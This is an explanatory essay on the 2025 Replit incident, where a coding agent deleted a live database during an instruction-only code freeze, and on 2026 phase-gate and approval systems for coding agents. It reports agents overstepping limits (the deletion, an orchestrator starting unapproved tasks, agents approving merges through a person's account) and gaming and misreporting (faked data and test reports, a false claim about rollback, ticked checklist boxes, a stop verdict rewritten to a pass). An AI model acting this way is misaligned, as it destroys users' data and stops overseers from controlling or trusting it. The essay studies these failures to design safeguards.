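During a Debian freeze, software can block a package even if its maintainer has forgotten the freeze date. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin declared a code freeze by typing an instruction into a conversation with an AI agent. No software enforced the freeze, and the agent then deleted his live database.

Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses. The agent came from Replit, whose online service lets people create an app by describing it in ordinary language (*vibe coding*) and publish it there. The agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*.

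### From first prototype to deleted database

Most of the chronology comes from Lemkin's own posts, many of which appear in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). On 12 July he wrote that he had built a prototype in a few hours. Within days he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. In three and a half days he spent $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan.

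Then he began to distrust the agent. He wrote that it had spent a whole day covering up bugs with fake data and reports, and that it had misreported a unit test, an automatic check of one small piece of a program. In a video he described a database of 4,000 records about people who did not exist. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces a post of 18 July in which he also complained that the agent had been "constantly ignoring code freezes".

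The same post puts the deletion at the end of the previous day, after Lemkin and the agent had rewritten the app's main pages. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies, according to SaaStr's own account, *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of his database and that Replit's rollback feature could not restore databases. This was false. Lemkin reported in another post of 18 July, which LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces, that the rollback had worked.

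He went back to building the next day. On 20 July he tried again to freeze the code, failed, and wrote that apps like Replit have no way to enforce a freeze. By his account, the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he posted this.

### Which parts have independent support

The deletion is the best-supported claim, because Replit confirmed it. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on 20 July that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable. NDTV reported that he promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem to establish what had happened. Masad acknowledged users' complaints about code freezes, but he didn't confirm what Lemkin had told the agent or when.

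There is also good evidence that the agent was wrong about rollback. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide stated that a rollback reverses database changes. Neon, which hosted the databases, had already announced that Replit's checkpoints saved both code and data. Some later summaries still treat the data as permanently lost, including the OECD's AI-generated entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*.

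Lemkin is the main source for the fake data, the misreported test and what the freeze instruction said, since he didn't publish his exact prompts. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters and connects them with code changes during the freeze. But in The Register's report, Lemkin's remark about the eleven warnings follows the description of the fictional people, so it isn't clear what the warnings prohibited. This matters because deleting a database after being told to leave the code alone is a different mistake from deleting it after being told not to touch the database.

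The agent's explanation of its own actions is the weakest evidence. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" after database queries came back empty. One of his questions, reported in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, already accused the agent of deleting everything without permission during a freeze. A language model will readily write a confession to match such a question, and panic is the sort of reason a person might give.

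The agent's other statements also give reason to doubt its account. It was wrong about rollback, and Fortune reported that it wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", although Lemkin had been building for only about nine days. The empty queries may have been real, and a log of the agent's commands could confirm them, but it couldn't show that the agent panicked. Even a complete account of why the agent issued the command wouldn't explain why the database accepted it.

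### What a release engineer would expect

A release engineer told about a freeze would want to know what it covered, when it ended, who could grant exceptions and which system would block a forbidden change. Debian defines all four for its later freezes, but Lemkin's freeze had no system to block changes.

The freeze's scope was also a problem. A code freeze normally covers the program, and deleting customer records doesn't change the program. Lemkin apparently meant something broader, since he called it a "code and action freeze". Enforcing that would have required removing the agent's write access to both the project's files and the database.

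Lemkin had no practical way to do this. At the time, a Replit app used one database for both testing and live customers, which SaaStr admits it hadn't realized. The agent needed to write to the database to build the app, so it could also write to the live data. Lemkin's announcement changed what the model had read, but left its access as it was:

| | What the agent had read | What the database would accept from it |
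|---|---|---|
| Before the freeze | Instructions to build the app | Reading, writing and deleting |
| During the freeze | The same, plus instructions to change nothing | Reading, writing and deleting |

A phase-gated decision takes the phase as an input. Here the model received the phase as text, but the database, the only component that could have refused the command, did not.

Sharing one database also made normally harmless work risky. Running tests is usually safe during a freeze, and release teams encourage it. But tests often create and delete records, and Lemkin found that Replit couldn't guarantee that running a unit test wouldn't delete a database.

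According to SaaStr, Replit had no planning-only mode, so even discussing next week's work during a freeze meant talking to an agent that could still edit the app.

A freeze that exists only as an instruction can work with people, as Debian's first freeze does. But Lemkin's agent, unlike a Debian maintainer, had no reputation or place in a release to lose.

### How often agents ignore a freeze

One incident can't show how often agents obey such instructions. SaaStr describes more than 100 hours of work with the agent, but Lemkin posted when it broke a freeze and not when it kept to one. People are much more likely to post about a deleted database than about an uneventful week. Replit has also since moved to much newer models. By autumn 2026 its users could choose Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Terra, according to Releasebot's *Replit Updates & Release Notes* (2026), so even a reliable failure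 rate for the 2025 agent would be a poor guide to the current one.

Other cases offer limited help. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* cites a similar report from the same month, in which Google's coding agent Gemini CLI deleted a user's files after misinterpreting a sequence of commands. That seems to have been a plain mistake, with no sign that anyone had declared a freeze. Santos-Grueiro's experiments, in which agents could still publish after the owner had withdrawn permission, are closer to Lemkin's case. They show that the same gap can appear with other models, but they were designed to test for it, so they don't show how common it is in ordinary use.

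The case for enforcement doesn't depend on agents disobeying often. Suppose an agent breaks a freeze on one action in a thousand, and takes 1,000 actions while the freeze lasts. If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one violation is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An agent that disobeyed a hundredth as often would bring this down to about 1%. That might be acceptable for a prototype, where most violations would be small edits that are easy to undo, but less so for a database that thousands of customers depend on, especially when the agent's write access is so easy to remove.

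### What each remedy fixes

Masad announced several changes within days of the deletion. SaaStr examined them one at a time and was fairly positive, though it doubted that Replit could yet enforce a freeze. Each one addresses a different part of the failure:

| Remedy | What it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate development and production databases | The agent's ability to change live data | Unwanted changes to the code |
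| Easier restoring of earlier versions | The damage after a mistake | The mistake itself |
| Access to Replit's documentation for the agent | The false statement about rollback | False statements on other subjects |
| Planning-only mode | The need to discuss plans with an agent that can edit | A freeze on the whole project |

None of them deals directly with the fake data and test results. The agent can still falsely report that a test passed, so the user needs a way to check without relying on the agent. Lemkin drew a similar lesson about rollback, telling Fortune that he would now challenge the agent's statement and find out for himself.

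### Separate databases

Separating the databases is the most important remedy, and the one that would have prevented this deletion. The separation was in beta soon after the incident, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Replit's *Development and production* now describes a setup in which the agent works on a development database and can't modify the production database that serves the published app. The two have different addresses, and the agent's sessions connect to the development one.

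In February 2026, Replit let the agent query production data as well, through a read-only copy (Replit, 2026). The agent can investigate a problem with live records but cannot change them there.

Blocking the agent from writing to the production database in every phase is stronger than a freeze in one respect, because nobody has to remember to declare it. It also works whether the agent misunderstood an instruction, ignored it or never received it.

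Changes to the database's structure still reach production when the owner publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the owner test the app on a copy of the production database, and applies the changes only after the owner approves. This is a real gate, but it relies on the owner to understand what they are approving. Suppose the agent renames a column from "company" to "employer". According to Replit, the data in that column is lost unless the owner confirms during publishing that this is a rename. A professional developer would probably spot the danger, but many of Replit's customers chose the service because they aren't developers.

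The separation also took a long time to reach everyone. Under an older system, copying an app also copied its database address, so the original, the copy and their published versions all shared one database. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's database was deleted.

Some users would rather not have the separation. In the forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a user who finds it annoying during active development asks for the old arrangement back. One reply suggests pointing the production app at the development database, which would recreate the conditions of July 2025. Another suggests asking the agent to write a script that copies development data into production. The protection presumably covers only databases that Replit manages, so an owner who gives the agent the password to an outside database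 would have to restrict that access separately.

The kind of rollback that recovered Lemkin's data now restores only the development database. Replit's *Data recovery* describes a separate history for production that goes back seven days by default.

### Plan mode

Replit (2025) introduced the planning mode on 5 September, about seven weeks after the deletion. Replit's *Plan mode* describes a switch below the chat box that lets a user ask questions and develop a list of tasks without changing the project's code or data. The agent starts building once the user approves the plan.

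But Replit's *Plan vs build mode* describes planning as something users request in ordinary words, "without a separate mode". Users who want only a plan should tell the agent so explicitly. The two descriptions may apply to different parts of the product, since the switch isn't available in every kind of chat. Someone who only asks for a plan in words, without using the switch, is relying on an instruction, as Lemkin did.

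It is also unclear whether the switch removes the agent's editing tools or just tells the agent not to use them. A post in the forum thread *New agent Build & Plan modes* concludes that there is no technical restriction, but that conclusion appears to be based on the agent's description of itself. This is poor evidence for the same reason that the agent's talk of panic is.

Other companies use the name "Plan mode" for both designs:

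- In Posit's *Plan mode*, the assistant can still edit files and run code, but has an instruction to avoid doing so unless necessary.
- In Stacker's *Plan, design, build mode*, the user's choice of mode determines which tools the agent receives with each message. Plan mode is read-only for the app's pages, records and settings.

Only Stacker's version has an enforcement point. A user might not notice the difference for months, because an agent that follows its instructions behaves the same way under both designs. A user can partly test this by asking the agent, in Plan mode, to change an unimportant file. If the file changes, the mode is only an instruction. A refusal reveals little, because the agent may just be following its instructions.

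A code freeze should cover everyone who works on the project, and only someone with the proper authority should be able to grant an exception. Even an enforced planning mode doesn't meet this standard, because whoever is chatting with the agent can leave the mode with a click.

### Freezing the code in 2026

Lemkin's complaint that nobody could enforce a code freeze is now partly out of date. On 30 October 2026, Replit introduced Cloud Agents for companies that keep their code in GitHub or GitLab. According to Releasebot's copy of the release notes, these agents work in isolated copies of the project and submit each change for the company's engineers to review. The company can therefore enforce a freeze with an ordinary repository control, making the main branch read-only. Agents can keep proposing changes during the freeze, but none will enter that branch.

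A week earlier, Replit had released a feature that lets an agent do more without review. Its Monitoring Agent investigates problems in a published app and can attempt to fix them in the background. The owner normally reviews and publishes each fix, but an experimental setting, Auto-republish, lets the agent publish fixes that have passed the agent's own validation. Owners can configure both automatic fixes and republishing, according to Replit's *Monitoring a deployment*.

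Automatic repair could be very useful when an app goes down while its owner is asleep. But an owner who wants a freeze would have to turn Auto-republish off. If they only told the agent in a chat to stop making changes, a background fix might still reach the live app.

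## Two systems that build phase gates for coding agents

Branch protection can keep an agent's code out of a release, but it can't check whether anybody reviewed the specification before the agent started coding, or whether the running program is the one a person approved. Two systems from 2026 check both. Rel(AI)Build makes agents finish each phase of a project before they start the next. Loop Engineering ties every human approval to one exact version of the work.

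### Rel(AI)Build and its seven phases

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes Rel(AI)Build, a commercial product of the IT company Happiest Minds that runs on top of existing coding tools such as Cursor and Claude Code. A coordinating agent, the *orchestrator*, assigns tasks to specialist agents, while ordinary program code tracks the phase and decides whether the project may move on. Madatha didn't want a language model to make that decision, because one unpredictable component can't be trusted to control another.

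| Number | Phase | Pause for a person at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Specification | Approve the specification |
| 1 | Design | Approve the design |
| 3 | Implementation | None |
| 4 | Test | None |
| 5 | Review | None |
| 7 | Security | Review before release |
| 8 | Finalization | Approve the final merge |

The numbers 2 and 6 are reserved for optional extra phases. To get from one phase to the next, a project has to meet these conditions:

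- The previous phase has ended. An agent also can't end a phase that never started.
- The record shows that the orchestrator handed work to every specialist that the phase requires.
- In the specification phase, one of those specialists was a specification reviewer. This applies only to tasks in the tiers M and L, which Madatha calls critical.
- If specialists wrote files, a security scan of the lines they added found nothing.
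- The agents have made at most three automatic attempts to repair a failure. After that, a person takes over.

A team can set the limit on repairs anywhere from one to five. Madatha chose three because research found that language models' debugging becomes much less effective after two or three attempts.

Setting this limit in code matters. In *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering*, Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues (2026) ran similar pairs of writing and reviewing agents with limits set either in software or only in the prompt. The agents with software limits stayed within them, while those with prompt-only limits often exceeded them, and one reached 67 iterations against a limit of 30.

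A person's rejection resets the repair counter to zero, so a phase that people reject *k* times allows up to 3 × (*k* + 1) attempts. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) shows why resets like this need care. Two steps can reopen each other forever if each has its own repair budget and a later failure can reopen a finished step. The paper's solution is a single budget for the whole project. Rel(AI)Build has no such budget, but an agent can't reset the counter without a human rejection, so it can't create an endless loop alone.

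### A build that stopped at the last phase

Madatha's example is a task-management service with 26 acceptance criteria, which are statements of what the finished program must do. The example covers only the last phase in detail, but the rules determine most of what had to come before it:

1. In the specification phase, a person approves the list of criteria. The software then stores a *hash* of the file, a short string computed from its contents. Any later edit would produce a different hash.
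2. A person approves the design. If the orchestrator tries to start implementation before the design phase has ended, it gets the error "PHASE ORDER VIOLATION" and the phase stays as it was.
3. Specialist agents write the program. As they work, they record which files and tests belong to each criterion, and the security scan checks the lines they add.
4. Testing, review and the security phase follow in order, and a person reviews the result before release.
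5. In finalization, a check compares the criteria with the agents' records. Criterion 18 had code but no recorded test, so the phase couldn't end and the merge was blocked.

An audit later added the missing test record, and all 26 criteria then counted as verified. Madatha calls it a "post-delivery" audit and doesn't explain how a build with a blocked merge was delivered.

The check found a gap that a person could easily have missed among 26 criteria. But it detected a missing record, which is only a rough sign of a missing test. An agent could have written a good test and forgotten to register it, or registered a test unrelated to criterion 18.

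### The log

Rel(AI)Build logs every change of phase, including rejections, with the time and the user. Madatha calls the log "hash-chained". In a hash chain, the hash of each entry covers both its own content and the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If somebody deletes the fifth entry, the sixth no longer matches its hash. To hide the deletion, they would have to recompute every later hash.

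The verification code in the paper is weaker because it recomputes each line's hash from that line alone, so hᵢ = H(entryᵢ). This catches anyone who edits a line without updating its hash. But someone could delete a line recording that a person rejected the design, and every remaining line would still pass. The product may use a stronger check than the published code, but the list of fields in a log entry doesn't include the previous line's hash either.

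Someone who can rewrite the entire file can defeat even a true hash chain, unless a copy of the latest hash is kept elsewhere. Madatha concedes that the system's integrity checks don't defend against an attacker with privileged access to the developer's machine.

### What the conformance tests establish

A *conformance test* checks whether software follows its own stated rules. Madatha started with 237 agent definitions, files that set out an agent's instructions and permissions, and translated them into the formats of seven coding tools without errors. Madatha then introduced violations on purpose:

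| Violation | Number | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed after the software had recorded their hashes | 10 | 10 |
| Agents that claimed tools above their permission level | 15 | 15 |
| Dangerous commands and file paths | 20 | 20 |

The phase software also gave the right error when a test tried to take phases out of order, skip a required specialist or skip the security scan. Madatha gives no count for these tests, although they matter most for phase gates.

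Madatha is cautious about these results. The dangerous commands were written to match the patterns the software looks for, so a perfect score was expected. Even a random sample of 20 would have been weak evidence, just as a sterility test on 20 units can miss contamination in a batch of medicine.

As Madatha says, the tests are also not formal verification. They cover only the sequences of requests that somebody tried, whereas a formal proof would show that no sequence could start implementation while the design phase was still open. Read literally, the paper's main text exempts phase 1 from the rule about order, which would let design start before the specification was finished, but the appendix applies the rule to phase 1 too. A test that skipped a later phase would pass under either version, so it would not reveal which one the system followed.

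Bhardwaj and colleagues went further by proving that their own system always stops and never marks a step as done without a verdict from a separate checker. They add that the proof doesn't rule out a wrong verdict.

Madatha also states that the system can't tell whether the code is correct and doesn't solve *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads. A malicious instruction that looks like a legitimate acceptance criterion might pass the automatic checks, leaving the human reviewer as the main defense.

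Nobody has measured how much time the phases add or whether they improve the software. Happiest Minds nevertheless advertises that early users modernized their software up to 40–60% faster and tripled their engineering productivity. Madatha's paper doesn't support these figures and says that a controlled study has to come before any claim about productivity.

### Loop Engineering: approvals as single-use receipts

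*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents work on MewDesign, a commercial AI design product. Developers also use "loop engineering" for any practice of running agents in loops, as in *Loop Engineering: Building Blocks, Adoption, and Impact* (2026).

At MewDesign, five automated loops share the work. Each has a job and a list of things it may not do:

| Loop | Job | What it may not do |
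|---|---|---|
| Issue Planner | Investigate a problem and publish a plan | Write code or approve its own plan |
| Approved Builder | Carry out the approved plan in a separate copy of the code | Go beyond the plan or merge release branches |
| Preview Guardian | Review the newest version against the plan and the tests | Silently rewrite branches it doesn't own |
| Test Release Controller | Release an approved version to the test environment and check that it runs | Release to production |
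| Master Reconciler | Bring the records up to date after people release to production | Merge or authorize that release |

Each loop reads the current state of the project from GitHub, does its job, writes down the result and stops. The loops don't send each other messages, so a new loop never has to rely on another agent's summary.

People approve the plan, the release to the test environment and the release to production. An approval for the test environment is a *receipt* with seven fields: who gave it, the action, the target, the version, the scope, the time of issue, and whether anyone has used it. The version is a *commit*, a snapshot of the whole project with its own identifier.

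If *r* is the receipt, *G* is the current state of the project and *H(G)* is the newest commit, the receipt is valid only under this condition:

valid(r, G) ⇔ trusted(r.actor) ∧ r.target = target(G) ∧ r.version = H(G) ∧ allowed(r.action, r.scope) ∧ ¬r.consumed ∧ fresh(r, G)

The symbol ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not", so a single false part makes the receipt invalid.

### How one new commit voids an approval

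Suppose a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code, repairs MewDesign's export button. Ana is on the list of people who may approve releases. She approves commit a41f for the test environment. Ten minutes later, the Builder notices a typo in an error message and adds commit b92c to fix it. This invented example gives the following results:

| Condition | What it requires | Before b92c | After b92c |
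|---|---|---|---|
| trusted(r.actor) | Ana is on the list of approvers | True | True |
| r.target = target(G) | The receipt is for this pull request and the test environment | True | True |
| r.version = H(G) | Ana approved the newest commit | True | **False** |
| allowed(r.action, r.scope) | The requested action is within what Ana permitted | True | True |
| ¬r.consumed | Nobody has used the receipt yet | True | True |
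| fresh(r, G) | The receipt hasn't expired and nothing else has voided it | True | True |

The pull request still has the same number, title and branch, and Ana's comment is still on the page. But the release can't go ahead until she approves b92c. If the Builder removed its correction in a third commit, the files would be identical to the ones Ana approved, but her receipt would still be void because the third commit has its own identifier.

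This condition means that no human or agent has to judge whether a change is small enough to ignore, though it seems excessive for a typo. Under the other conditions, an approval for testing doesn't permit a production release, and a used receipt can't release the same commit again.

Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, provides evidence for binding an approval to the whole project. Many approvals cover a single file, such as the script that deploys a program, but the script also reads other files. If one of those sets the program's access to stored data, someone could change that access without touching the approved script. In 20 public projects, Hossen found 542 commits that changed at least one file the approved run would read. In 296 of them (55%), the approved file stayed the same, so checking only that file would have missed the change.

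Binding to a commit catches all of these changes, but any unrelated edit also voids the approval. Hossen's alternative is to bind the approval only to the files that the run reads. In the same projects, about one commit in ten would then have required a new approval. Those files are hard to identify, however. When Hossen asked coding agents to list them, the agents sometimes gave different lists for the same task, and two lists for a deployment left out every file that described what to deploy. Hossen therefore recommends that the checking software verify the list.

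For MewDesign, commit binding seems the better choice. Each receipt is for one release that usually follows soon, so there is little time for unrelated edits to void it. Commit binding would be much more annoying for a permission meant to last for weeks.

### The evidence from MewDesign

Pang and colleagues examined 50 records that the loops left on 26 GitHub issues and pull requests over about two days in July 2026. Five pull requests reached a "test lock", a record of the exact version waiting for a test release. Three of these were released to the test environment, and two stopped before the merge. The team rightly doesn't present this as a success rate, because the sample was small and not random.

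They follow one case in detail:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:17 | The Planner publishes a plan |
| 05:59 | A reply contains the approval phrase plus other text, and the system doesn't accept it |
| 08:03 | A reply contains exactly the required phrase, and the Builder can start |
| 11:40 | The Guardian records its review |
| 12:42 | The Test Release Controller locks the version |
| 13:52 | A person approves that exact commit |
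| 14:16 | The new version is running in the test environment and passes its checks |
| 14:59 | A further review leads to a new commit, which voids the approval and the test evidence |
| 15:56 | The Guardian refuses to reuse old test results and stops |

The first nine hours include almost four hours of waiting for valid approvals. The reply at 05:59 caused two of those hours. Requiring exact wording is irritating when someone just adds "thanks", but it means the software never has to interpret a reply such as "approved, but change the button first".

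At 14:16, the evidence had to come from the running service, because MewDesign's deployment system had once accepted a request before the new version was running. The Controller now checks which version is running, whether it has restarted, and whether two end-to-end tests pass. Drug batch release also doesn't allow one kind of evidence to substitute for another.

GitHub tests a pull request by provisionally merging it with its target branch. Before the stop at 15:56, the tests had passed, but on a provisional merge that was out of date. Checking only the pull request's newest commit could have missed this, so Loop Engineering also stops when the target branch has changed.

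This one observed case of the gate working shows that the design is feasible, but not how often the gate would fail. Nobody tried to get around the controls, interrupted the loops on purpose to see whether they would recover, or compared the system with other ways of organizing agents. The person who designed most of the system also analyzed the records. Pang and colleagues state all of these limits.

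### Who declares the phase

In Rel(AI)Build, the orchestrator requests the end of a phase, and the phase software checks a set of conditions before allowing it. An agent can't get a condition skipped by arguing. But none of the conditions in the paper's pseudocode checks whether a person has approved the work. The code uses the pause for a person only to calculate how much of the phase was active work. Madatha describes the four pauses as mandatory and lists only "selected" conditions, so an approval check may exist elsewhere, but the paper doesn't explain how the software detects human approval.

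Loop Engineering is clearer on this point. The loops write most of the progress records, so agents do declare many of the phases. But the Builder can't start, and the Controller can't release, without an exact reply from someone on the list of approvers.

A study of a similar workflow shows what can go wrong when a model interprets the reply. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) analyzed their own use of Claude Code on nine pieces of work, including software, books and the paper itself. Almost all of their gates were instructions to the model. Once, the orchestrator asked whether to replace the figures in a book chapter, took an unclear reply as a yes, and added four tasks to the approved list. A reviewing agent warned that nobody had approved the new tasks, but the orchestrator edited them and started them within two minutes. Abdo and Brom later had to order it to restore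 the old figures.

### Whether an agent can write the evidence

A gate is much weaker if the agent can supply the evidence for its own work. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this *self-attestation*. Even a strict standard makes little difference if the agent chooses the value that the gate compares with it.

Rel(AI)Build depends partly on self-attestation. Agents record which specialists did the work and which test belongs to which criterion. Madatha calls the second record an "honor-system component". The security scan is better because a script searches the actual changes, but it is required only when the record shows that specialists worked on the phase. An orchestrator that wrote the files itself might avoid the scan, unless the phase also required a specialist. The records are ordinary project files, and Madatha describes no lock that would stop an agent with write access from editing them.

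*IACDM* (Moreira, 2026) reports the same problem in another system, which takes coding agents through eight phases. At first, agents ticked a box for each condition, and the software checked that the boxes were ticked. Agents regularly ticked the box for a document listing possible weaknesses in the design, but the document was almost always missing. Moreira now requires the document to exist. The rule for tests is stricter, because a separate process has to confirm that they pass and the agent has no tool for writing that result. An agent could still edit the underlying file directly, but faking the work is now usually harder than doing it.

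Abdo and Brom found that it also matters who judges the evidence. Their orchestrator compared the project's files before and after each block of tasks, and was supposed to stop if it found a change that no task had declared. It reported such changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped the work in only four. In one case, it recorded a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong line, so the original record survived. Most of the 11 changes were harmless, and six came from a file-syncing program, but the rule still required the orchestrator to stop.

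Loop Engineering does better on evidence about the program, since its test results and its information about the running service come from separate systems. Its evidence about people is weaker. The automation writes to GitHub through a person's account, so GitHub's records can't reliably show whether a person or an agent wrote a comment. Pang and colleagues don't say whether that account is also on the list of approvers. If it is, an agent could write an approval that meets every condition in the formula.

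This has already happened at another company, a financial technology startup that required someone other than the author to approve each change (Manji, 2026, *Who Approved This?*). Of the 263 changes merged under this rule, 71 (27%) were approved only by a coding agent using the technical lead's account. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals by the lead. An agent therefore needs its own account, and that account shouldn't be able to approve anything.

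### What happens outside the workflow

Rel(AI)Build's phases control when a project moves forward, but each agent keeps the same tools in every phase. If a coding agent started writing the program during the design phase, the phase software wouldn't stop it. A check might flag the changed files, but only after the edit.

Rel(AI)Build does have separate protections against dangerous actions. In Claude Code and Cursor, it checks each command against a list of known attack methods before the command runs. Other coding tools, including Codex and Windsurf, do little or nothing to enforce the permissions Rel(AI)Build gives them. A company could therefore lose much of the protection by moving the same agent to a different tool, even if the rules stayed the same.

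At MewDesign, each loop gets the tools and access intended for its job, and no loop may release to production. This limits the damage from an agent that ignores the workflow. But Pang and colleagues acknowledge that some prohibitions exist only as instructions. A new commit could also arrive in the short gap between checking the newest commit and acting on the result. Similarly, two loops could both find that nobody was working on a task and start it at the same moment.

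Neither system would have protected Jason Lemkin's database if the agent had the password and a way to connect. The startup in *Who Approved This?* had a related problem, because its agents could switch off the gate on code changes, merge a change and switch the gate back on. Whoever sets up such a gate has to deny the agent access to both what the gate protects and the gate's own settings.

### The cost of strict gates

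If the obvious answer is to demand more evidence at every step, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopSkill*, show what that can cost. Their system accepts a result only if the task, the code, the report and several other identifiers all match. They gave it real software bugs to repair within 30 minutes, and gave the same bugs to an ordinary coding agent and to an agent with a separate reviewer:

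| System | Bugs repaired |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 14 of 20 |
| Agent with a reviewer | 11 of 19 |
| LoopSkill | 7 of 19 |

None of the 19 LoopSkill runs completed its workflow, including the seven that repaired the bug. The largest group of failures, eight, occurred because the agent's report did not match the required format or identifiers. The agent had to copy long codes and choose between several similar ones, and one mistake could block a good repair.

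The team cut the study short after seeing early results, so they treat the numbers as exploratory. Thirty minutes is also short for a system designed for long projects. But a gate that never lets finished work through is not usable yet. The team suggests having software fill in the codes, which would keep the check just as strict and give the agent less to get wrong.

In a trial with twelve projects, Moreira saw the gate block four whose tests had passed, because the software couldn't read the test output. The agents worked around the gate and reported doing so. Moreira considers this a reasonable response to a faulty gate, and now wants every refusal to include what the gate detected, so that people can tell a real failure from a broken check.

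## Holding an agent's effects until release: a worked example

Rel(AI)Build and Loop Engineering mainly control code, but an agent that prepares a release may also need to email customers, change a live database or issue refunds. An invented example shows how well phases suit each of these actions.

A hotel-booking website uses an agent to prepare version 12 of its service. The work has four phases:

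- *Build*: the agent adds features.
- *Stabilization*: the agent looks for faults and fixes them.
- *Freeze*: the code stays as it is while the release manager decides whether to release it.
- *Release*: version 12 goes live and customers hear about it.

The release manager records each change of phase in a system that the agent can read but not edit.

### Seven actions in four phases

The table gives one reasonable set of rules. "Hold" means that the system does nothing until an authorized person approves the request.

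| Action | Build | Stabilization | Freeze | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the release branch | Allow | Hold | Refuse | Refuse |
| Test on a copy | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Read live customer records | Refuse | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| Email customers | Refuse | Refuse | Hold | Hold |
| Drop a column from the live database | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Hold |
| Deploy to production | Refuse | Refuse | Hold | Allow |
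| Issue a refund | Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold |

The agent can always experiment on a branch of its own, so the first row covers only the branch that will become version 12. Tests are safe in every phase as long as the copy contains made-up customers and can't reach the real payment and email services.

Made-up customer records are also good enough for building features, so the agent doesn't need live ones in the first phase. If a fault later appears only with real data, a person can approve access to a few named records. Announcements have to wait until the freeze because a feature might still be dropped before then.

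*Deploying.* The agent can prepare the deployment during the freeze. The manager ends the freeze by approving one exact version, and the agent needs no further approval to deploy that version in the release phase. Deploying it to twenty servers may take twenty tool calls, but Zhou and Zhang point out that several calls can carry out a single approved decision. The system would still refuse to deploy any other version.

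*Dropping the column.* Suppose the database has a column of fax numbers that version 11 stopped using. GitLab's developer guide, *Avoiding downtime in migrations*, spreads the removal over three releases. The program ignores the column in the first release, and developers drop it in the second and remove the instruction to ignore it in the third. Running copies of the program store the database's structure and can fail if a column disappears too early. GitLab expanded its explanation of this step after a production incident, according to *Update "Avoiding downtime in migrations" docs*. Whether the system should allow the drop therefore depends on what version 11 did as well as on the current phase. If version 12 were the first to ignore the column, the system should refuse to drop it even in the release phase.

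The refunds row is the same in every phase. A customer who paid twice shouldn't have to wait for a software freeze to end, and a wrong refund does the same harm in any phase. Support staff can give the agent the payment number, so it doesn't need to read the customer's record.

Other people might fill in the table differently. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture, lets agents read automatically if their credentials are narrow enough, but suggests two approvers for deleting data. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who judged the risk of 125 agent actions agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

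### While a request waits

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes how a system can hold a request while the agent works on something else. The system saves the tool's name and all its inputs, sends them to the approver, and gives the agent a number for the pending request. After approval, the system runs the saved request, so the agent can't, for example, add recipients to an approved email.

As in Santos-Grueiro's experiments, an approval can stop being valid before the agent acts. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves an invoice update and then blocklists the vendor. On the booking site, a refund request might wait overnight while an employee refunds the customer by hand. Running the saved request in the morning would refund the customer twice.

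UT Austin's sample code therefore checks the conditions again just before the action. Its approvals work only once, like the receipts in Loop Engineering, and expire after 15 minutes. That is long enough for a refund, but an announcement approved during the freeze may not go out for days. It would need a longer limit or a second approval.

### Held, undone or compensated for

Database designers faced the same problem decades ago. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) described a transaction as a change that happens completely or not at all. According to Virginia Tech's slides of the same title, the system can achieve this by keeping a log that lets it undo reversible actions and by delaying actions with real-world effects until the transaction commits.

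Some real-world effects allow *compensation*, a further action that makes up for the first without restoring the original situation. The example's seven actions compare as follows:

| Action | Can it wait for approval? | What can people do afterward? |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the release branch | Yes | Undo it from the version history |
| Test on a copy | Yes, but there is no need | Undo it by deleting the copy |
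| Read customer records | Yes, but work that needs the records stops | Neither undo it nor fully compensate |
| Email customers | Yes | Send a correction, which doesn't undo the first email |
| Drop a column | Yes | Undo it only if somebody saved the data |
| Deploy | Yes | Reinstall version 11, then compensate customers for any wrong bookings |
| Issue a refund | Yes | Compensate by charging the customer again, if they agree |

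*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing a change exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its user must already have the authority to restore it, and nobody outside may have seen or acted on the change. GitLab's sample script for reversing a dropped column fails the first condition because it adds the column back without its old data.

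Restoring a backup can also destroy later work. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, a colleague edited a file after the agent did, and restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's edit every time. Merging the versions kept the colleague's edit if the two edits were in different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged and the conflict unresolved. If the booking site restored its whole database from last night's backup to recover the fax numbers, it would lose today's bookings.

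If the payment service stops responding just after the agent requests a refund, the agent can't tell whether the customer has the money. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a blind retry in this situation creates a duplicate. The agent should check with the payment service whether the refund went through before it tries again.

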